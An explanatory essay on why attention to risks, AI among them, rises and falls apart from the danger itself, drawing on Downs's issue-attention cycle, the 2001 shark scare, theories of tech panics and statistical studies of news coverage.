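# Why attention to AI risks rises and falls independently of the problem, and how to tell a lapse from a solution

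## What attention, concern and the problem are, and how each is measured

Public attention to a risk is the amount of time, space or activity that people, news organisations and governments give it, whatever they think of it. A front-page story that mocks a danger counts as much as one that warns of it. Attention tends to jump after an accident or a disclosure and then fade. The economist Anthony Downs described this pattern in 1972 as an issue-attention cycle with five stages. Attention sometimes rises and falls with the danger itself, and many people assume that a risk that fills the news must be growing and that one that has dropped out of the news must be under control. Checking that assumption requires measuring attention and danger separately, and both are hard to measure.

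Concern is how worried people say they are when asked, and it can stay level while attention rises and falls. Policy attention is the hearings, bills, laws, agencies, budgets and summits that governments devote to the subject. The underlying problem is the likelihood and size of the harm, whether or not anyone is paying attention. Nobody can observe all of the problem, so researchers use real-world indicators, which are meant to measure it independently of how much attention it gets. Much of the difficulty comes from indicators that depend slightly on attention without anyone having noticed.

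### Attention

Attention is usually measured by counting articles or minutes of airtime, and the result depends heavily on which outlets are counted. *Numbers* (Bower, Briese and colleagues, 2001), a short item in Time magazine, compared a week's coverage of Chandra Levy, an intern who had gone missing in Washington. NBC's evening news spent 37 minutes on her, ABC's spent 9 and CBS's spent none. A researcher who sampled only CBS that week would have recorded no attention to one of the biggest stories of the summer.

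A count can also rise while the share falls. Suppose newspapers print 1,000 articles on a technology one year, 100 of them about accidents, and 3,000 the next, 150 of them about accidents. Accident coverage has risen by half, but its share has dropped from 10% to 5%. (Coverage of AI incidents has likewise grown while its share of AI news has fallen, according to the OECD's *AIM*, an automated monitor of press reports.) The count is the better measure of how often a reader will come across the subject, and the share is the better measure of how much coverage it gets relative to other subjects. The two are nearly equivalent for an evening newscast of fixed length, because extra minutes for one story have to be taken from another.

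Both of these measure what editors supply, not what audiences take in. To measure audience attention, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has for years asked people how closely they follow particular stories. Broadcasting & Cable's *Public More Closely Followed 9/11 Anniversary Than Media* reported that in one week of September 2010 a third of the public followed the anniversary of the September 11 attacks very closely, while the major national media gave it 2% of their news space. Coverage can also exceed audience attention. In the week of Hurricane Irene in 2011, the uprising in Libya took 25% of the news space, and Next TV's *Pew*, a report on the same polling series, put the share of people who followed it more closely than any other story at 5%. That share is low partly because each person could pick only one story.

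Search volume is closer to behaviour than poll answers are, because people search without a pollster prompting them. Google Trends, the usual source, reports searches for a term as a share of all searches rather than a count, and rescales that share so that its peak in the chosen period equals 100. The figure can therefore fall because other searches increased, even if the number of searches for the term did not change. It also doesn't distinguish people who search for "shark attack" out of fear from pupils doing homework.

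### Concern

Gallup has asked Americans since the 1940s to name the most important problem facing the country, and political scientists have long used the answers to track which issues matter to the public. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the question runs two things together: how important an issue is to people, and how far it is currently a problem. In simplified form, his model gives each issue a score for each person:

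score = *b* × |*S* − *Q*|

Here *b* is the weight the person attaches to the issue, *S* is what the person wants, and *Q* is current policy or conditions. The "most important problem" is the issue with the highest score. Mentions of a hazard can therefore fall because people care less about it, because conditions improve, or because another issue has overtaken it. In the last case, neither the hazard nor anyone's opinion of it has changed. Wlezien found signs of this in Gallup's figures for 1945 to 2000, where combined mentions of economic and foreign problems moved almost exactly opposite to mentions of everything else. A hazard that troubles everyone somewhat, but nobody most of all, also gets almost no mentions.

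Worry questions ask about one hazard at a time, so hazards don't compete with other issues for the answer. Pew Research Center's *Terrorism Transforms News Interest* (2001) includes a worry question and an attention question from the same autumn. In early October 2001, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that another terrorist attack would come soon, and 73% were following news of the September attacks very closely. By mid-December, the share who were worried had fallen to 52% and the share following the news very closely had fallen to 60%. Worry fell faster than attention, so a researcher who used either one as a stand-in for the other would have misjudged the speed of the decline.

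Worry questions are a poor measure of how likely people think a harm is. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) describe an experiment in which people said what they would pay to avoid an imagined electric shock that was painful but not dangerous. The median offer was $7 when the chance of the shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. To avoid a $20 penalty instead, the offers were $1 and $18. The payments were hypothetical, but the 99-fold difference in probability changed the offers far less for the shock than for the penalty. A high worry figure may therefore reflect little more than how unpleasant a hazard sounds.

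### Policy attention

Hearings, bills and laws are easy to count because legislatures keep good records. The counts include bills that die in committee but miss enforcement and routine work, such as an inspector's monthly checks of the same valves over twenty years. A law's date can also mislead, because the law may pass years after the alarm that prompted it.

Policy can also change faster than the hazard it addresses. Zeckhauser and Sunstein write that the Clinton administration, three days before it left office, proposed to cut the permitted arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The Bush administration immediately suspended the new limit, then reinstated it after a public outcry, though nothing suggests that the amount of arsenic in the ground had changed in the meantime.

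### The problem, and reports of it

The usual indicator of the underlying problem is a database of incidents. The Florida Museum of Natural History keeps a careful one, the International Shark Attack File. In 2023 its staff looked into 120 alleged encounters between sharks and people, any of which a newspaper might have called a "shark attack". They confirmed 69 as unprovoked bites, which *The ISAF 2023 shark attack report* (Florida Museum of Natural History, 2024) defines as bites on a live person, in the shark's natural habitat, with no human provocation. Another 22 were provoked bites. The rest included nine bites on boats, two on people who were already dead, and sixteen cases that the staff could not confirm.

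Even a clean database holds only what reached it. An identity helps here:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share published

If actual incidents rise by 50%, the share detected halves, and the share of those published stays the same, reports fall by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.75). If detection dropped by only a third, reports would stay flat while the problem grew by half. The identity behind this calculation is true by definition, provided false reports have been removed, so it proves nothing by itself, but it helps analysts ask which factor changed. Attention can change both detection and publication, because alarmed people look harder and editors following a story print cases they would have ignored the year before. Some of the evidence for a scare may therefore result from the scare itself, and harm can go unreported when attention is low. The remedy is a constant-effort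 measure, an indicator that people collect in the same way and with the same diligence throughout, so that a fall in the figures can't be due to people looking less.

A count of incidents doesn't measure danger by itself, because it also depends on how many people are exposed and how many incidents are reported. Sharks bit 12 people off Florida in 2004, the state's lowest total in more than a decade. George Burgess, who directed the International Shark Attack File, attributed the drop to a run of hurricanes that kept people out of the water, according to University of Florida's *UF Study* (2005). When the worldwide total fell from 71 in 2007 to 59 in 2008, he suggested in a Florida Museum of Natural History release that a recession had kept families away from the beach. In Times Higher Education's *Eyewitness* (2001), he attributed the high count for 2000 to people spending more hours in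 the water and to more incidents being reported over the internet, which are changes in exposure and detection rather than in sharks. These were an expert's judgements, and he gave no figures for hours spent in the water to support them.

### The four combinations

Attention can rise or fall, and the problem can get worse or better, in any pairing.

| | Problem worse | Problem better, or no worse |
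|---|---|---|
| **Attention up** | An economic downturn, when more people name the economy as the top problem | Shark attacks in the summer of 2001 |
| **Attention down** | Tuberculosis in New York City, which climbed in the 1980s after the city had cut back its control programme | The ozone layer, after countries stopped making the chemicals that thinned it |

A fall in attention while the underlying problem remains is a lapse. From the coverage alone, tuberculosis and the ozone layer would look alike.

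### The shark scare of 2001

On 6 July 2001 a bull shark bit off the arm of Jessie Arbogast, an eight-year-old boy, in shallow water off the Florida coast. His uncle dragged the shark ashore and surgeons reattached the arm. The American networks covered the attack as the extraordinary story it was, then went on to cover the bites that followed. Time put sharks on its cover at the end of July, and in August helicopters filmed hundreds of sharks gathering off south-west Florida, probably on their yearly migration. In early September sharks killed two people, in Virginia and North Carolina. Sharks were the third biggest story of the year up to that point, measured by minutes of airtime on the three broadcast networks. A Time columnist later called the coverage a feeding frenzy, and included the magazine's own cover in that criticism.

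Many Americans came away believing that 2001 had set a record for attacks, according to spiked's *Summer of the shark?* (2003), an article in a British online magazine. The File's counts, as Fox News' *Shark attacks were down in 2001 believe it or not* gave them, were these:

| Unprovoked attacks | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 85 | 76 |
| Deaths worldwide | 12 | 5 |
| United States | 54 | 55 |
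| Florida | 38 | 37 |

Headlines about this table said that attacks had gone down, which is true of the worldwide figure but slightly too strong as a summary. The File's first published count for 2000, carried by CBS News, was 79, and the total had risen to 85 by the time the 2001 figures came out. If we compare the first counts for each year, the drop is three, not nine. Even a drop of nine could be chance: if bites arrive at random, two years with the same underlying rate would differ by that much about half the time. In American waters, which were what American viewers cared about, attacks went up by one. The scare may also have lowered the year's total by keeping some people out of the sea. Nothing in the counts looks like an epidemic, or like any change big enough to account for the coverage.

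The shark scare stopped on 11 September 2001, though no one had made the water safer. Spiked calls the end of the coverage abrupt, which is plausible given how much airtime terrorism took up. TVWeek reported that Andrew Tyndall, who times the networks' newscasts, counted 938 minutes on terrorism in October 2001 out of roughly 1,250 minutes of news, which left about 310 for everything else. Pew Research Center's *The War on Terrorism* found that celebrity and lifestyle items all but vanished from the evening news that autumn. Shark stories would probably have declined anyway as the beach season closed, but not overnight. The worldwide attack totals, which would have calmed people, appeared only in February 2002, five months after the scare ended, in an Associated Press report carried by Cayman Compass, *2001 shark attacks bloody but not a record* (2002).

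Serious subjects also compete for attention in this way. When an American Airlines jet crashed in New York in November 2001, 48% of the public followed the story very closely, compared with 69% for the 1996 crash of a TWA jet off New York, which killed fewer people. Pew Research Center attributed the difference to the focus on terrorism. Terrorism's own share of Tyndall's minutes then fell from 49% that November to 9% the following June.

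### A strong claim and a weak one

Calling attention "independent" of a problem can be a strong or a weak claim. The strong claim is that the two are unrelated, so knowing whether a hazard had grown would not help predict whether coverage of it had. The weak claim is that attention depends more on events, novelty and competition from other news than on the level of danger.

Wlezien's figures count against the strong claim of no relation. Between 1973 and 2000, more Americans named the economy as the most important problem when an index of leading economic indicators worsened, and fewer did when it improved. He found the same for foreign affairs, but there he measured the problem by how many Americans disliked Russia, which is itself an opinion and so makes a weaker test. The economy may be a favourable case, too, since people feel a recession in their own wages without needing the news. Still,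 one clear exception is enough to refute the claim.

The weak claim is better supported. A vivid event started the scare and a much larger one, the September 11 attacks, ended it, while the number of shark attacks on Americans hardly changed. Shark attacks also fit the psychology of the shock experiment. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, the published version of their paper, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) list them as an example and argue that governments neglect probability in much the same way as the public they answer to. There is less support for a popular explanation of the scare, that there was little other news that summer. In the months before September 11, an average of 23% of the public followed the typical story very closely, which Pew noted was about normal for the years since 1990.

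However, one summer cannot show how much the danger itself affects coverage. American attacks went from 54 to 55, so the case shows what happened to coverage when the hazard barely changed, but not what would have happened if attacks had doubled. Measuring that effect requires long data series on hazards that grew or shrank.

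## Theories of why attention to a risk rises and falls

Social scientists have offered several explanations of why attention to a risk rises and then falls. Most roughly agree that it rises when something dramatic happens and reporters, campaigners and politicians react to the event and to each other. They disagree about why it falls. The public may have seen what a solution would cost, another subject may have displaced the risk, a legislature may have passed a law, or people may have got used to the danger. These causes leave the danger in very different states, so it matters which one was responsible.

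### The cost of a solution

In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) proposed the issue-attention cycle to explain why Americans had become alarmed about the environment so much faster than the environment had changed. He thought the cycle's five stages almost always came in the same order, though their length varied by issue.

1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups may already be alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are usually far worse at this point than they will be once the public takes an interest. Downs's examples were racism, poverty and malnutrition.
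2. Then comes alarmed discovery. A dramatic series of events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, frightens the public. Enthusiasm comes with the fright, because people believe that society can fix the problem quickly. Downs put this confidence down partly to the pressure on American politicians to claim that every problem has a solution.
3. The public learns what a solution would cost. Money is only part of it. Someone usually benefits from the arrangements that cause the problem, often millions of people: cars produce smog and traffic jams, and they also get their owners to work.
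4. Interest declines. Some people lose heart, some feel threatened by the subject and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. Around this time a newer issue usually reaches its own second stage and draws people away.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

The last stage still differs from the first. While interest was high, governments created agencies and programmes, and most of these carry on afterwards. The issue can also regain attention when it is linked to a later one. Downs therefore expected issues that have been through the cycle to receive more attention, effort and concern on average than issues the public has yet to discover. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the American government had set up for its War on Poverty. It was still running when he wrote, but with far too little money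 to reduce poverty decisively. The example still partly supports his point, because although Congress replaced the office in 1975, Head Start, a programme for poor preschool children that the office had launched, continued for decades afterwards.

Not every problem goes through this whole cycle. Downs wrote that those that do generally meet three conditions to some degree. First, the people who suffer from the problem are a minority, usually under 15% of the population by his reckoning, so most people have nothing in their own lives to remind them of it. Second, the arrangements behind the problem benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Car owners and the highway lobby, for example, gained from a ban on spending fuel taxes on public transport. Third, the problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or has lost them. Americans kept asking about the causes of riots while television showed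 them every night, but interest dropped sharply when the riots stopped, or at least when television showed fewer of them.

The shark scare of 2001 was a poor candidate for the cycle under those conditions, because shark attacks are exciting. It didn't follow the cycle either, since the coverage stopped before anyone had worked out the cost of safer beaches. This doesn't count against Downs, who was writing about lasting social problems, but it does show that attention can collapse without his third stage.

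It is harder to say what evidence would count against Downs, partly because he hedged. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noticed that he applies the cycle to "most key domestic problems" in one place but says in another that many problems escape it. They also found it unclear whether the public discovers the cost before or after the government acts. The order matters because an agency that already has staff and a budget will not disappear when people lose interest. Downs also set no limit on how long a stage may last, so a defender can always say that an issue that has held attention for ten years is still in its second stage.

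Some findings would still count against the cycle. Attention to an issue that meets all three conditions might stay high for decades, fall before anyone had begun to argue about costs, or return to where it was before the public discovered the issue. Researchers have since tested parts of the cycle using government records and other data, and Gupta (2015) summarises their work in an Oxford handbook chapter.

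### Competition for limited space

In Downs's account, a newer issue helps end interest that was already weakening. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk made competition central to their explanation. Their 1988 article *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* starts from "public arenas", the places where people present problems to each other, such as newspapers, television, legislatures, courts, campaign groups and foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can deal with at once. A newspaper has a limited number of columns, and a committee has a limited number of days for hearings. Individuals are also limited by how much sympathy they have left over from their own troubles.

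The number of problems in public view therefore depends on the capacity of the arenas, not on how many harmful conditions exist. For example, a half-hour evening news program would have no more airtime if the country acquired twenty new hazards.

Far more problems compete for attention in the press and government than can receive it. Hilgartner and Bosk argued that drama and novelty strongly influence which ones do, since stories lose their effect on readers with repetition. Too many similar claims at once can exhaust the attention available for them, even if every claim is sound. Institutional schedules also matter, because a hazard discovered during a summer recess may not get a hearing. Editors and officials prefer problems that match their culture's existing worries, and political interests keep some subjects out.

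Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*, describe the resulting steep hierarchy of attention in three levels. A few problems reach celebrity status. A larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep them in public view. Most get little attention.

Links between the arenas explain why a problem can climb this hierarchy so fast. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about a contaminated river. A senator reads it and calls a hearing, the newspaper covers the hearing, and a campaign group quotes both stories in a letter to its donors. The river is now getting attention in three arenas, although nobody has found any more contamination. Attention stops growing when the arenas have no room for more, when a more dramatic problem arrives, or when the people promoting the issue run out of new things to say about it.

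Those people often respond by describing the problem in a new way, and Hilgartner and Bosk expected these new descriptions to come in successive waves. This can mislead anyone who measures attention by counting a keyword. A count of articles that contain "global warming" will fall if writers switch to "climate change", even if they give the subject as much space as before.

If Hilgartner and Bosk are right, attention to a hazard should fall when a strong rival appears, whatever the hazard itself is doing. The end of the shark coverage on 11 September 2001 is an unusually clear example. Most cases are harder to test because a newscast has a fixed length, so some other story always gains when editors drop one, even if they drop it out of boredom. Evidence for the model must therefore show that the rival rose first, for reasons of its own. Repeated cases in which a hazard lost its audience during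 a quiet week, with no rival, would count against the model. So would a period in which many problems gained attention together without displacing others, in arenas that had not grown.

### What governments drop, and when

A legislature is one arena among many, but unlike a newspaper it can change the hazard. The political scientist John Kingdon studied how subjects get on and off its agenda. In the late 1970s he interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that a subject gets a serious hearing when people recognise a problem at the same time as someone has a worked-out proposal ready and the political mood allows action. He called such a moment a policy window. These windows are short, and an election or a change of mood can close one even if the problem hasn't changed.

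Kingdon gave several reasons why problems drop off the agenda:

- The government acts, or tries to and fails. After a law, people feel that someone has dealt with the matter. After a failure, they stop spending time on a lost cause.
- The conditions that drew notice change, as when an indicator turns down or a crisis passes.
- People get used to the condition, or put a different label on it.
- Other problems push it aside.
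- Fast growth in attention levels off by itself, as it does with any fashion.

The first and second reasons can each result from a real solution, but they can also occur without one. For example, a law can pass and have no effect, or an indicator can fall because inspectors have stopped looking. The third reason is close to what sociologists of technology call rhetorical closure, in which people treat a matter as settled even though no one has removed the problem.

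Kingdon's list is an excellent guide for investigating a particular case, but it is weak as a theory because almost any fall in attention will match one item or another. One claim drawn from it can be tested. If the feeling that someone has acted is enough to end interest, attention should fall after a law passes whether or not the law works. A researcher could compare hazards where inspectors enforced the law with hazards where they ignored it. If attention stayed high where inspectors ignored the law, then legislators and voters were following results more closely than Kingdon thought.

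Kingdon's brief windows don't explain why governments so often ignore a problem for years and then do a great deal about it at once. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones took up that question in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and in later books. They borrowed the name of their theory, punctuated equilibrium, from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that stay the same for long periods and then change quickly.

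The theory depends on how institutions handle information. A government can deal with thousands of subjects at once if it leaves each to a specialist committee or agency. These specialists make small adjustments that outsiders rarely notice. But a president or a whole legislature takes up only one subject or a few at a time. A problem that needs more than the specialists can or will do must therefore wait for the leaders' attention while bad news about it accumulates.

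Suppose a hazard grows by one unit a year, and the legislature acts only when the gap between the hazard and existing policy reaches ten units. The legislature does nothing for nine years, then changes policy by ten units in the tenth, although the hazard grew by only one unit that year. The change is late but exactly matches the hazard's growth over the decade, though it would look like hysteria to anyone who saw only the tenth year.

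In practice the correction may not be exact. Once leaders take up a subject, new participants join in, critics take it to committees and courts that had never dealt with it, and politicians copy each other. Baumgartner and Jones describe the history of American nuclear power this way. For about two decades after the war, a friendly agency and a friendly congressional committee controlled policy. Critics then took the subject to other institutions, and in the 1970s Congress abolished both the agency and the committee. Because of cases like this, Baumgartner and Jones call it incomplete to treat institutions as fixed causes of policy, even though most last for decades.

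Budgets provide the best-known evidence. If yearly changes in spending were the sum of many small, independent influences, they would follow a bell curve, and a change of more than three standard deviations would occur about 3 times in 1,000. In American budgets, both tiny and enormous changes are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Serial processing would produce this pattern, but so would a government that responded promptly to problems that arrive suddenly, as wars and oil shocks do. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing spending with a real-world measure of the problem. If that measure had jumped just before each jump in spending, the case for long neglect would be weak.

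For Baumgartner and Jones, falling attention mostly means that leaders have handed the subject back to specialists. They expect policy to then stay near its new level for years, with small adjustments. This is fine if the last big change was about right, but if it was too small, the gap between policy and the problem starts to grow again while leaders aren't watching.

### Signals that people strengthen or weaken

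Roger Kasperson and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, asked why some risks that experts consider minor cause an enormous public reaction. They described the process in terms borrowed from radio. An accident or a scientific finding sends out signals, and "amplification stations" such as scientists, reporters, agencies, campaign groups and neighbours select some of them, make them stronger or weaker, add their own interpretation and pass them on. Kasperson and colleagues expected a stronger reaction when there is a lot of information, when experts dispute it in public, when someone dramatises it, and when it carries symbolic meaning, as the word "nuclear" does.

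The reaction then has effects of its own. Buyers avoid a product, house prices fall near a site, victims sue, and voters demand rules that may affect companies far from the original accident. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation of the whole American nuclear industry and strengthened opposition to new plants.

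Signals can also weaken at each step, which the framework calls attenuation. Radon is a common example. This radioactive gas seeps into houses from the ground and, by official estimates, causes thousands of lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, but people can't smell it, no one is to blame for it, and it causes no accidents for reporters to cover.

Kasperson and colleagues' framework is better at explaining how large a reaction gets than when it will end. Presumably the signals run out or the stations lose interest, but explaining this requires theories of competition. The framework also allows for attention to change the danger, which the other accounts mostly do not. If amplified fear leads to a rule that makes plants safer, attention has reduced the problem, and the ripple effects continue after newspapers stop covering it.

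The word "amplification" implies that there is a correct level of concern, which the framework usually bases on experts' estimates of harm. But members of the public may be weighing things that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as whether the people exposed agreed to the risk or whether a single failure could kill thousands, so some of what looks like amplification may be a disagreement about what matters.

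A second difficulty is that a researcher can explain any result by waiting to see how strongly people reacted before deciding whether the signal was amplified or attenuated. A fair test would fix the estimate of harm and the features of the information in advance, then predict the reaction from them. The framework would fail if the size of reactions closely tracked deaths and damage, or if disputes and drama made no difference.

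### Panics about new technologies

Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, though many parents today would be happy for their children to listen to radio plays.

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses Preston's study to ask how worries of this kind end, given that research so rarely settles them. She proposes a four-stage cycle. First, a technology spreads, and people come to believe that it shapes society by itself and that nobody can steer it. (In one study she cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped.) People connect the technology with a current problem, such as teenage violence. Politicians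 then take up the worry, which lets them appear as defenders of children, and ask scientists for answers, often with funding.

The third stage, which Orben calls wheel reinvention, is the original part of her account. Scientists who study the new technology start over because they have no general theory for applying what others learned about the last one. They ask whether the technology harms children in general, then which children and which kinds of content, and later whether troubled children might also be more likely to seek it out. Researchers have asked nearly the same questions about addiction to radio, comics, television, video games and social media. In the fourth stage, their results arrive too late to guide policy, a newer technology becomes popular, and public concern moves on to it, which starts the cycle again.

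Orben expects worry about a technology to end when its successor spreads, whatever the evidence about the old one shows. Television and comics are two of her better examples. Studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive, but they did little to calm its critics, and an American task force named television violence as a major contributor to the country's violence. After the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for delinquency in 1954, legislators restricted them. Adolescent aggression continued, and later critics blamed it on video games, YouTube and song lyrics.

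Orben's account leaves open whether the end of such a panic is a lapse. The comics story suggests that comics were never the main cause of aggression, in which case forgetting about them did no harm. But critics might also drop a technology that does real damage when a newer one appears. Orben would be wrong if parents typically stopped worrying after a convincing study, or before a newer technology had arrived. Her account would also be weaker if old worries regularly persisted alongside new ones, as they easily could when a child has both a games console and a phone. Most of her examples concern children's leisure, and the cycle may not extend to technologies whose failures kill people at work or poison a river.

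Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, tell a more cheerful story about some of the same history. Their "tech panic cycle" also has four stages:

1. In Trusting Beginnings, few people know the technology and fears are low, until what they call alarmists start to warn about it.
2. In Rising Panic, journalists, threatened industries and politicians repeat the warnings, until fear reaches a peak that they name the height of hysteria.
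3. In Deflating Fears, people use the technology and find that it is useful and that the warnings were exaggerated.
4. In Moving On, the technology is ordinary and the alarmists have found something newer.

Orben attributes the fall in attention to distraction, while Grady and Castro attribute it to familiarity. If they are right, attention fades because the danger was small to begin with, or because society and markets adapted to it. They cite the histories of printed books, recorded sound and films. Newspapers in the 1920s blamed jazz for suicide and murder, and a German physician blamed it for tooth decay.

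Grady and Castro applied the cycle to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music on request, in May 2023. Italy's data protection authority had just banned the chatbot ChatGPT, members of the European Parliament were adding rules for such systems to the EU's AI Act, and more than 25,000 people had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. Grady and Castro took these as signs of Rising Panic, and ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* (2023), the press release for their report, described the panic as still climbing towards its peak. They based their prediction on the general rule that "Fears increase, peak, then decline over time as the public becomes familiar" with a technology and its benefits, but gave no date. They advised governments to hold off on new laws aimed directly at generative AI until the last stage of the cycle,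 and to aim any necessary rules at actual harms.

The Center for Data Innovation, which published the report, is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (the ITIF of the press release), a Washington think tank whose donors include large technology companies. Companies that sell AI would gain from lighter regulation. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but Grady and Castro themselves treat funding as a reason for suspicion. They accuse alarmists of exaggerating to attract funding, and they mention that a nonprofit founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI could end humanity, received nearly $15 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020. A reader who trusts Yudkowsky less because of this funding should be equally wary of the center because of its own.

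Grady and Castro's own cases don't fit the cycle neatly. In 1942 the American musicians' union barred its members from making recordings. It wound down the ban after a Senate committee hearing, in return for royalties, so the musicians' fears subsided partly because they were paid. Fears about films subsided only after British censors and Hollywood's production code had restricted what films could show. The fears might have faded anyway, but these cases don't show that they would have. Grady and Castro concede that the absence of a harm doesn't prove there was no risk.

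The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Old warnings about printed books, records and films look silly because all three became normal parts of life. Warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol were right, so people don't call them panics. A sample of false alarms can show how a false alarm ends, but not how likely a new alarm is to be false.

An argument from the philosopher David Collingridge, which Orben discusses at length, also counts against the advice to wait. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's effects to regulate it well. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around it, and control has become slow and expensive. A government that waits for the last stage of the cycle will act when it knows the most about the technology but has the least ability to control it. Whether waiting is still wise depends on how bad the harm could be, which we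 can't learn from the rise and fall of public fear.

The 2023 prediction is hard to refute because it has no date, so any continuing worry may be a peak that has yet to pass. Its proposed mechanism, that familiarity calms people, is easier to test. Worry should fall as more people use the technology, and polls taken since 2023 make it possible to check whether it has. If use spread for years and worry held steady or grew, that would be strong evidence against the explanation, even if news coverage declined.

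### The expected pattern after the peak

Downs would draw almost the same curve of attention as Grady and Castro, a steep rise and a slower fall. Downs thought the problem was usually still there after attention fell, while Grady and Castro think it was mostly imaginary, so no amount of data on attention could show who is right. Continued activity after the peak is not evidence for Downs's view in particular either, because Baumgartner and Jones also expect governments to keep doing more than before, and Kasperson and colleagues expect new rules to outlast the coverage.

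Several of these causes can affect the same case at once. For example, a law may pass in the same week that a war breaks out, when people are already bored with the risk.

| Theory | Cause of the fall | What happens to the problem | Expected pattern after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downs | The public sees the cost, loses heart or gets bored | Largely unresolved, though new programmes may help | Gradual decline, occasional revivals, a higher average than before discovery |
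| Hilgartner and Bosk | Rivals take the space, or the drama runs out | Could go either way | A fall when a strong rival rises, then possible returns under a new definition |
| Kingdon | Action, failure, changed conditions, habit, rivals or fashion | Solved in some cases only | A fall after a law passes, whether or not the law works |
| Baumgartner and Jones | Leaders hand the subject back to specialists | Contained if the big change was large enough; otherwise the gap grows again | Long stability near the new level of policy, then another jump |
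| Kasperson and colleagues | Fewer signals, or people who pass them on more weakly | May shrink if the reaction produced effective rules | Coverage falls while rules, stigma and distrust continue |
| Orben | A newer technology draws the worry away | Unknown, because research has not settled it | The same questions return about the next technology |
| Grady and Castro | People become familiar with the technology and its benefits | Small from the start, or reduced as society adapts | Worry falls as use spreads, with brief "micropanics" |

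## Statistical studies of whether attention follows the problem

Researchers have compared long series of news coverage, opinion polls and government activity with real-world conditions. These comparisons can show whether attention and a problem moved together, but they are much weaker evidence of why, because an event such as a war changes the hazard, the coverage and the government's plans at once. A few studies avoid this difficulty by finding or creating a change in attention unrelated to the hazard.

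### Coverage compared with conditions

In one of the earliest studies, *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973), G. Ray Funkhouser counted articles on 14 issues in three American news magazines over the 1960s and compared the counts with answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question and with official statistics. The issues with the most articles were mostly the ones the public ranked highest, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean the same order). Coverage matched the statistics less well. Articles on the Vietnam War, campus unrest and urban riots peaked a year or two before the events did.

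In Funkhouser's data, coverage of the Vietnam War peaked in 1966, about two years before the number of American troops did, but 1966 was also the year in which that number grew fastest, by roughly 200,000. Editors may have been responding, reasonably, to the rate of change rather than the level. The result is often cited as proof that the press ignores reality, but with only about ten yearly figures per issue, nobody can tell which explanation is right. Under either one, a hazard that has stopped growing but is still at its worst would get less coverage.

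Natural disasters make a better test because there are thousands of them and each has a date and a death toll. Fetzer and Garg (2025) used 135 million articles, published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries, to measure how foreign coverage of a country changed after a disaster there. Coverage rose, and the rise was strongly related to the number of deaths. Coverage was also heavily skewed towards earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, with less for floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Attention to disasters therefore depends on both the harm and the kind of event. The death toll is an imperfect measure of harm here, though, because rescuers can count the dead in a collapsed building within days, while deaths from a heatwave often appear only in estimates published months later, after coverage has ended.

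A study of a single hazard can't show how its news coverage compared with that of other hazards. In *Media amplification under the floodlight* (2025), Bryce, Dowling and colleagues therefore collected 271,854 American news articles about risks of every kind, published by 17 national outlets between January 2000 and July 2021. Each article used the word "risk" and at least one related word, such as "hazard" or "threat". Software then sorted the articles into 32 topics based on which words tended to occur together.

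To find the big stories, Bryce and colleagues removed seasonal patterns and long-term trends from the daily counts and found 237 days with abnormally high coverage. A story counted as a major event only if it produced at least two such days within a month, with at least 15 articles on each. Fourteen events qualified, including Hurricane Katrina, the financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They lasted 40 days on average, ranging from 2 days for tension between the United States and North Korea to 169 for the pandemic's effects on sport and entertainment. Together they made up only about 3% of the articles, which suggests that most risk news is routine.

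The method can miss slow hazards. Because the researchers removed long-term trends before looking for peaks, a subject whose coverage rose steadily for twenty years would not have counted as an event. Climate change may be one such subject. Removing trends was reasonable for finding sudden stories, but the resulting list of events can't serve as a list of the risks that gained attention.

During the pandemic, risk news as a whole grew by 72%, yet coverage of the opioid crisis and women's health fell, which Bryce and colleagues call crowding out. They had no measure of the hazards themselves, but by the official count, American deaths from opioid overdoses rose from about 50,000 in 2019 to about 69,000 in 2020. Coverage fell while the problem grew by more than a third, which makes this a clear lapse in the news, if not necessarily in government. Some of the fall may be an artefact, because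 the software could have filed articles about overdoses during lockdown under infectious disease. The 72% growth also complicates the idea of a fixed carrying capacity, because some risks lost coverage even as the space for risk news expanded.

### How large a peak is and how long it lasts

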